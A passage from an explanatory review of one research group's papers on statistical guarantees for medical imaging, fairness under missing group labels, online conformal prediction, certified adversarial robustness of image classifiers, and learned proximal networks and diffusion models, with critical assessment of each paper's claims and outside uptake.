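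A guarantee on average error does not certify a particular patient's scan. An average error of 10% could mean that every scan misses 10% of its pixels, or that one scan in ten misses all of them. *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* addresses this problem with a general method that can limit the average error among the worst cases. This would give more protection against scans with very large errors, but it still would not certify any single scan.

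The guarantee also requires future scans to resemble the calibration scans. A new scanner, a lower dose or a different mix of patients can break it. Calibration also needs a clean version of every noisy scan. Simulated noise is added to a clean scan, so that version already exists, but a hospital would have to get one another way, perhaps by scanning the same object at two doses. With sem-CRC, the limit for the liver applies to the pixels that SuPrem labels as liver. SuPrem's labels matched human annotations fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.83 to 0.88, but if the cleaned-up image distorts an organ's outline, the labels may reproduce the error.

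### Patient groups with missing labels

A low average error across patients can hide a high error in one group, just as a low average across pixels can hide a high error in one organ. This is hard to check when the dataset doesn't record which group each patient belongs to. For example, dozens of radiologists annotated the chest X-rays for a public pneumonia-detection challenge, but the dataset did not include the patients' age, sex or race.

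*Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2022) assumes that a second dataset contains the group labels but not the diagnoses. A developer can train a model on it to predict the group, then use the predictions in place of the labels missing from the first dataset. The fairness standard is equalized odds, which requires a classifier to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in both groups.

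Suppose that half the patients are women, half of each sex are ill, and the classifier detects 85% of the ill patients labelled as women and 80% of those labelled as men. The apparent gap is 5 percentage points. But the sex predictor wrongly labels 1% of all patients as women and another 1% as men. In the worst case, all the mislabelled patients are ill. The ill patients in each labelled group make up 25% of all patients, so up to 4% of them are mislabelled. If the classifier detected illness in all the women labelled as men and missed it in all the men labelled as women, the true detection rates would be 89% for women and 76% for men. The true gap could therefore be as large as 13 points, and the developer can calculate this limit without knowing anyone's sex.

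The natural remedy is to equalize the rates between the predicted groups. Bharti, Yi and Sulam prove that this minimizes the worst case only if the sex predictor makes equally many mistakes in each direction. In one of their simulations with unequal mistakes, this remedy raised the worst-case gap in false positives above that of the uncorrected classifier. Their correction changes some of the classifier's answers at random, with probabilities that account for the imbalance.

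Bharti and colleagues tested the correction on CheXpert, which contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, using a sex predictor that was wrong 2.3% of the time. The correction reduced the largest possible gap in true positive rates from about 0.10 to 0.06, with a small loss of accuracy. They acknowledge that the natural remedy may have had a smaller true gap in this experiment. A developer without the sex labels could not have verified this, and would have had to choose between the correction's better guarantee and a possibly smaller gap.

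Equal error rates can also be the wrong goal. Breast cancer is more common in older women, and forcing equal false positive rates across ages could make a model miss more of their cancers. In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) turned to standards that require accurate risk estimates within each group. Multiaccuracy requires the average prediction to be right in every group, including overlapping ones such as women and Asian women. Multicalibration also requires this at each level of predicted risk, so that about 30% of the women with a predicted risk of 30% are ill.

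Their upper limit on a group's true violation is the violation measured on the predicted group plus a term for the group predictor's mistakes. That term is at most the predictor's error rate and can be smaller if the diagnostic model is very accurate.

The experiment on detecting fluid around the lungs used 127,118 CheXpert images and 14 groups based on sex and race. Adjusting a decision tree to be multicalibrated on the predicted groups lowered its worst-case violation from about 0.42 to 0.13. Two other models started at 0.11 and 0.12 and hardly improved. Their measured violations were already about 0.03, so most of their worst-case violation came from mistakes in predicting the groups, which adjusting the diagnostic model cannot remove.

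These numbers don't rule out large errors for small groups. The definition multiplies a group's error by its share of all patients, so a group that makes up 5% of patients can never have a violation above 0.05, even if every prediction for it is wrong. A worst-case violation of 0.13 therefore places no limit on that group's error.

### Coverage for every group as patients arrive

The groups can also change over time, for instance when flu season brings different patients into a hospital. Online conformal prediction handles this by adjusting its intervals after each outcome, so that about 90% of them contain the true value in the long run. But if a minority makes up 10% of patients, the intervals could miss the true value for every patient in that minority and still reach 90% overall.

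Existing methods can aim for 90% coverage in each patient group, but the user has to choose a learning rate, which sets how much the intervals change after a miss. A rate that works well in a stable month may be much too slow after a sudden change. *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (Bharti, Pal and colleagues, 2026) introduced POGO, an algorithm that doesn't require the user to choose a rate. POGO extends a method for overall coverage by Tuo Liu, Edgar Dobriban and Francesco Orabona, and it uses betting, as the Sulam group's tests for explanations do.

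POGO runs one betting game for each group, and the fraction of wealth it stakes depends on how often that group's intervals have missed. If they have missed 2 of the group's first 9 patients, more than the target of 10%, POGO stakes about 1.67 times the current wealth on another miss. A miss would multiply the wealth by 2.5, while a hit would reduce it by a sixth. The stake also sets the group's contribution to the width of the next interval, so repeated misses quickly widen the intervals. If the group's intervals have missed too rarely, its contribution becomes negative and the intervals shrink. The width of a patient's interval is the sum of the contributions from all the patient's groups.

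The guarantee is useful only for fairly large groups. With 50 groups, 50,000 patients and prediction errors between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees coverage within 4.7 percentage points of 90% for a group of 2,500 patients, but only within about 40 points for a group of 100.

In simulations of that size, POGO came within 3 points of its target coverage in every group and had the shortest intervals. It remained reliable after a sudden shift in one group, while one competitor with a shrinking learning rate failed. In a test on predicting length of stay from real intensive-care records in the MIMIC-IV database, POGO's intervals were slightly shorter than its competitors', but its coverage fell 1 to 2 points short of the target. Bharti and colleagues report this shortfall, but their conclusion that POGO "consistently attains the target coverage level for every group" is too strong.

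POGO also requires each patient's group memberships, so it does not solve the problem of missing labels. It receives each outcome before making the next prediction, whereas an intensive care unit admits new patients long before staff know how long the current ones will stay.

### Outside responses and clinical use

MICCAI, the medical imaging conference that accepted sem-CRC, publishes its reviews. One reviewer recommended rejection both before and after the group's reply, mainly because Fischer and colleagues had already calibrated uncertainty for separate organs in radiotherapy. Teneggi and colleagues replied that Fischer's method applies the same widening to all organs and does not try to minimise interval length. That is a real technical difference, but the reviewer was right that the basic idea was not new. A second reviewer could not tell how physicians or regulators would interpret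 the results, but accepted the paper after the group explained possible uses. Both reviewers assessed the method because the conference asked them to, so their comments are weak evidence of independent uptake.

*Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) describes sem-CRC as one of the advances that led to methods that adapt to an image's content, but this description alone does not count as uptake. *Segmentation-Guided CT Synthesis with Pixel-Wise Conformal Uncertainty Bounds* (2025) has a similar goal for synthetic CT images and draws on the general conformal literature by Anastasios Angelopoulos, Bates and others. This shows interest in this kind of guarantee but does not establish that the paper builds on K-RCPS. The group has released code for K-RCPS, sem-CRC and POGO, which makes the methods easier for others to use.

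The group used existing datasets for the experiments in all five of its papers, and it added noise or simulated the measurements in the CT studies. It did not give the intervals to a radiologist or measure an effect on patient care. Teneggi and colleagues suggest that clinicians could use sem-CRC to find the lowest radiation dose that keeps the intervals for a target organ short enough, and that regulators could set standards on the same basis. To test the first proposal, a hospital would need real scans at several doses, and radiologists would have to judge how short the intervals need to be.

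## Robustness to altered inputs and learned models of images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. For example, an altered photograph of a foxhound can still look like a foxhound to a person while the network labels it a fire truck.

A certified radius is a size below which no change to the input can alter the classifier's answer. Size usually means Euclidean length, so changing 100 pixels by 0.01 each is a change of size 0.1.

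### Units that stay off

Each unit in a standard network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. For any one image, many units are off in this way. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, used the inactive units to enlarge the certified radius. If a unit's sum is −3 and its weight vector has norm 10, its input has to move by at least 3/10 = 0.3 before the unit can turn on. Until then, its weights don't affect the network's output, so the analysis can leave them out. The smaller network that remains is less sensitive to changes in the image.

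Suppose the gap between the scores of the top two classes is 2, and a change of size 1 can shrink it by at most 10. The certified radius is 2/10 = 0.2. If leaving out the inactive units cuts the sensitivity from 10 to 4, the radius would rise to 2/4 = 0.5. But if those units are only guaranteed to stay off up to 0.3, the certificate stops at 0.3. In general:

certified radius = the smaller of (distance up to which the chosen units stay off) and (score gap ÷ reduced sensitivity)

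Relying on fewer units can help. Keeping only those most firmly off might give a sensitivity of 5 and a guarantee up to 0.45, for a radius of 0.4. Muthukumar and Sulam's algorithm searches for the best compromise. It tries a radius, works out layer by layer which units would stay off, and checks whether the score gap would remain.

Muthukumar and Sulam tested their sparse method on handwritten digits (MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN), using networks with two hidden layers of 500 units. RecurJac, an existing method, gave the best certificates for ordinarily trained networks. When training also pushed the units' weight vectors closer to perpendicular, the sparse method certified the most digits and was among the best on house numbers. It was also considerably faster. They left convolutional networks and ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, to future work.

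### Sparsity and performance on new data

The 2022 analysis also limited the error on new, altered images, but that limit was useless for networks with far more weights than training examples. In a companion paper at the learning theory conference COLT, Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks*, tackled the same difficulty for unaltered images. Their upper limit on the error is the sum of three parts:

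- the training error, counting answers that are right by only a small margin as mistakes;
- a penalty for training examples on which too few units are firmly off;
- a term that grows with the distance between the trained weights and a reference network, and shrinks as the training set grows.

Sparsity helps reduce the last term, which is the distance from the reference network relative to the size of the random weight changes used in the proof. When fewer units are active, those changes can be larger.

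The limit on the error rate was informative for a digit classifier with 100 hidden units. That network has 79,400 weights and had at most 55,000 training images, so classical arguments that count weights would give little information about its error rate. But the result required a reference network trained on 5% of the data. With all the reference weights set to zero, the limit was close to 1, which is almost uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1. Wider networks had a smaller share of active weights, which Muthukumar and Sulam think is why the limit did not grow sharply with width.

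### Whether a robust classifier can exist

Several papers prove that adversarial examples are inevitable, according to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023). Their proofs use the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where expanding a moderately large set by a small distance captures almost everything. If a classifier's mistakes form such a set, almost every image is close to a mistake. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023), Pal, Sulam and Vidal showed that this reasoning can fail when each class occupies a very small part of the space.

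They first proved that robustness requires some concentration. If a classifier withstands every change up to size ε, the images it handles correctly must lie at least ε inside the region it assigns to their class. In many dimensions, that inner region is tiny. For example, shrinking a ball from radius 1 to 0.99 in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, leaves about 0.04% of its volume. At least one class must therefore have nearly all its images in a very small volume, and if the classes are equally common, every class must.

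Two classes could occupy the same small region, so Pal and colleagues add a separation condition to the requirement of small volume. Each class must have a region that contains all but a share δ of its images, and at most a share γ of its images can fall within 2ε of another class's region. There is then a classifier with a worst-case error of at most δ + γ under changes up to size ε, but the proof does not give a practical way to find it.

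The small-volume premise is plausible for natural images, since an image with randomly chosen pixels almost always looks like static. Separation is less certain, because a badly written 5 can look like a 6, and a photograph can contain both a dog and a cat. The theorems don't give values of δ or γ for photographs, so they don't show how large ε could be in practice.

Pal and colleagues first suggest that image datasets might be concentrated, then write that "we now know that natural image distributions are concentrated". The second claim is too strong. They infer concentration from the robustness of human vision and from existing certified classifiers, so using it as evidence that a robust classifier exists would be circular. Concentration is necessary for a robust classifier to exist, but it can be a very weak condition. In their example, 95% of the images are dogs, and a classifier that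 always answers "dog" is quite robust.

To build a classifier, Pal and colleagues made the stronger assumption that each class lies near a flat, low-dimensional subspace. This cannot hold exactly for photographs, because a subspace that contains two images also contains every blend of them, and the average of two dog photographs looks like a double exposure. They acknowledge that real data may not satisfy the assumption.

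Pal and colleagues' classifier rebuilds each image from a few training images and can take a majority vote of their labels. Its certified region, within which its answer cannot change, is a polyhedron that can extend much further in some directions than in others. They compared it with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, on MNIST. With each image scaled to length 1, smoothing's certified accuracy fell below chance at a change of about 0.06. Attacks of about 0.4 brought smoothing's actual accuracy below chance, while the new classifier could still recover the right digit. This test favoured the new classifier because the attacks stayed inside its polyhedron. Pal and colleagues also looked for changes that smoothing withstands and their classifier does not, and they present the methods as complementary.

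In "Certified Robustness Against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization" (2024), Pal, Vidal and Sulam extended the approach to attacks that alter only a few pixels (ML Anthology, *Pal, Ambar*).

### Safe and unsafe corruptions

A certified radius treats all changes of the same size alike, but heavy blur can leave a rose hip recognisable when an equally large change turns it into something else. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, proposed a measure called projected displacement, which takes the direction of the change into account. It compares the change with the directions from the image towards training images of other classes:

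threat = the largest value, over those directions, of (distance moved in that direction) ÷ (half the distance to the other image)

If an image of another class is 10 units away, moving 4 units straight towards it gives a threat of 4/5 = 0.8. Moving 8 units at right angles to every direction towards an image of another class gives a threat of zero.

The group tested projected displacement on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using 30 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Measuring the largest change to any pixel could not separate the corruptions from changes that replaced the image with one of another class. Projected displacement could separate most of them, as could DreamSim, a similarity measure trained on human judgements, but projected displacement needs no such training. Severe weather effects and some digital distortions still got high threat values.

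The unsafe changes in this test replaced one photograph entirely with another, the same kind of change that defines the measure's directions. Smaller edits that alter the correct label would have been a harder test.

Muthukumar and colleagues then attacked six models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. They let each pixel change by up to 16/255 of its range, first with no other limit and then with an added limit on projected displacement.

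| Model | Accuracy, pixel limit only | Accuracy, both limits |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

An extra limit gives the attacker fewer options, so true robust accuracy cannot fall, and the higher accuracies do not mean that the models became more robust. The differences between models are more informative. XCiT-L12 gained the most, 13 percentage points, and moved from last place to fifth. But the attack was designed for the pixel limit, and the group only adjusted its results afterwards to meet the second limit. The group acknowledges that an attack designed for both limits could produce lower accuracies.

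One successful attack disproves a certificate, so certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under attack. The best of these six models could therefore have a certified accuracy of at most 25% at this pixel limit. Muthukumar and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that progress on RobustBench had plateaued. Randomized smoothing and related methods had produced useful certificates on ImageNet by 2023, whereas the older sparse certificates covered small networks on digits and house numbers. RobustBench results may have changed by late 2026, but that would not extend the sparse certificates to larger networks.

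### Networks that learn a penalty

Pal's argument depends on where natural images lie in the space of all possible images. Fang's work with Buchanan and Sulam tries to learn this from examples, for use in reconstructing images from blurred or incomplete measurements. A standard way to reconstruct an image x from measurements y is to minimise

½‖y − A(x)‖² + φ(x)

where A describes how the scanner or camera produces measurements, and φ is a penalty for implausible images. Many algorithms for this problem repeatedly apply a proximal operator, which maps a noisy input to the point that best balances closeness to the input against the penalty. For a single number y = 3 and the penalty |x|, the operator returns 2, because x = 2 minimises ½(3 − x)² + |x|.

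Engineers often replace this operator with a neural network trained to remove noise. This works well, but a general denoising network may not be the proximal operator of any penalty, so it is unclear what the algorithm is minimising. In *What's in a Prior?*, Fang, Buchanan and Sulam (2023) designed learned proximal networks to remove that uncertainty.

Rémi Gribonval and Mila Nikolova proved that a continuous map is a proximal operator exactly when it is the gradient of a convex function, meaning one that curves upwards like a bowl. Fang and colleagues therefore build a network ψ that takes an image and returns a single number. To keep ψ convex, they make the weights between its layers non-negative and use smooth, convex activation functions that never decrease. The gradient of ψ, which has one value per pixel, is the denoised image. This gradient is guaranteed to be a proximal operator for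 any weights that obey these rules, even before training. The penalty φ doesn't have to be convex.

### The likeliest image and the average

The architecture guarantees some penalty, but the network must be trained to learn the right one. Suppose a pixel is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a noisy camera records 0.5. A network trained to minimise squared error returns the average, 0.5, even though the pixel never has that value, because its expected squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a guess of 0 or 1.

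Fang and colleagues use a loss called proximal matching, which rewards only guesses very close to the truth. The reward is proportional to exp(−d²/γ²), where d is the distance from the truth and γ sets how strict the loss is. If the truth is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and γ = 0.1, a guess of 0 or 1 gets the full reward half the time. A guess of 0.5 is always off by 0.5 and gets about a hundred-billionth of the full reward. Guesses of 0 and 1 therefore score equally well on average, and far better than 0.5. The network's output varies continuously, so it can only approximate the jump between 0 and 1 with a steep rise near 0.5.

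For data with a continuous probability density, they prove that the best possible map approaches the likeliest clean image as γ shrinks to zero. The proof assumes enough data and a sufficiently flexible network. The likeliest image can still be wrong, and a sharp but incorrect image may mislead a radiologist more than a blurry average would.

The design also lets researchers calculate the learned penalty. If the network f turns y into f(y), then

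φ(f(y)) = y·f(y) − ½‖f(y)‖² − ψ(y)

In the example with y = 3, the output and ψ(3) are both 2, so the penalty is 6 − 2 − 2 = 2, which matches |2|. To find the penalty for a chosen image, an algorithm first searches for an input that the network would turn into that image. Fang and colleagues add a small quadratic term to ψ so that such an input always exists, though this reduces flexibility somewhat.

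The 2024 project page for *What's in a Prior?* shows how the penalty for MNIST digits changes as the group adds noise or blur, or blends two digits. The penalty is not convex along the blends, which is expected if most images between two real digits are implausible. The networks also removed blur from photographs of faces and reconstructed scans from about 30% of the usual measurements. Fang and colleagues describe the results as state of the art at the time. They prove that two standard reconstruction algorithms converge with these networks, but convergence does not guarantee that the result matches the patient.

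### Diffusion models with proximal steps

Fang, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scores*, applied proximal matching to diffusion models, the image generators for which the group had earlier calibrated uncertainty intervals. An ordinary diffusion model follows the score, the direction in which the probability of an image rises fastest, and calculates it at the current image. A proximal diffusion model uses the score at the image where the step will land:

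new image = old image + h × score(new image)

where h is the step size. The new image appears on both sides, so the model cannot calculate it directly. But the equation is also the condition for minimising ½‖x − old image‖² − h log p(x), where p is the probability density. A proximal operator solves exactly this kind of problem.

The proximal method can take larger steps without becoming unstable, as a simple example with one number and no random noise shows. Suppose the score is −10x and h = 0.3. Starting from 1, the ordinary method moves to −2, then 4, then −8, getting further each time from zero, the most likely value. The proximal method divides by 4 at each step, moving to 0.25, then about 0.06.

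Fang and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, about d/√ε steps are enough to bring the model's distribution within ε of the target in Kullback–Leibler divergence, where d is the number of dimensions. Cutting the error to a hundredth takes about ten times as many steps. For an image of 65,536 pixels and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 655,000 steps, far more than anyone would use in practice, so it is more useful for showing how the number of steps scales than for choosing that number.

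In experiments, two versions of the model converged significantly faster than conventional score-based methods when all of them were limited to a few steps. This is probably the more useful result for someone generating images, although it does not show an advantage over models designed specifically for very few steps.

### Use outside the group

*Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) lists the COLT paper in its references, but that alone does not count as uptake. The two papers' subjects also differ somewhat, since a network can have few connections while most of its units are active.

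The follow-up papers on the other methods come from the same circle of researchers, so they do not count as outside use either. Muthukumar, Pal, Sulam and Vidal wrote the 2025 paper on corruptions, and Fang, Buchanan and Sulam all co-wrote *Beyond Scores*. It is unclear whether researchers elsewhere have used the sparse certificates, the concentration theorems, projected displacement or the proximal methods.
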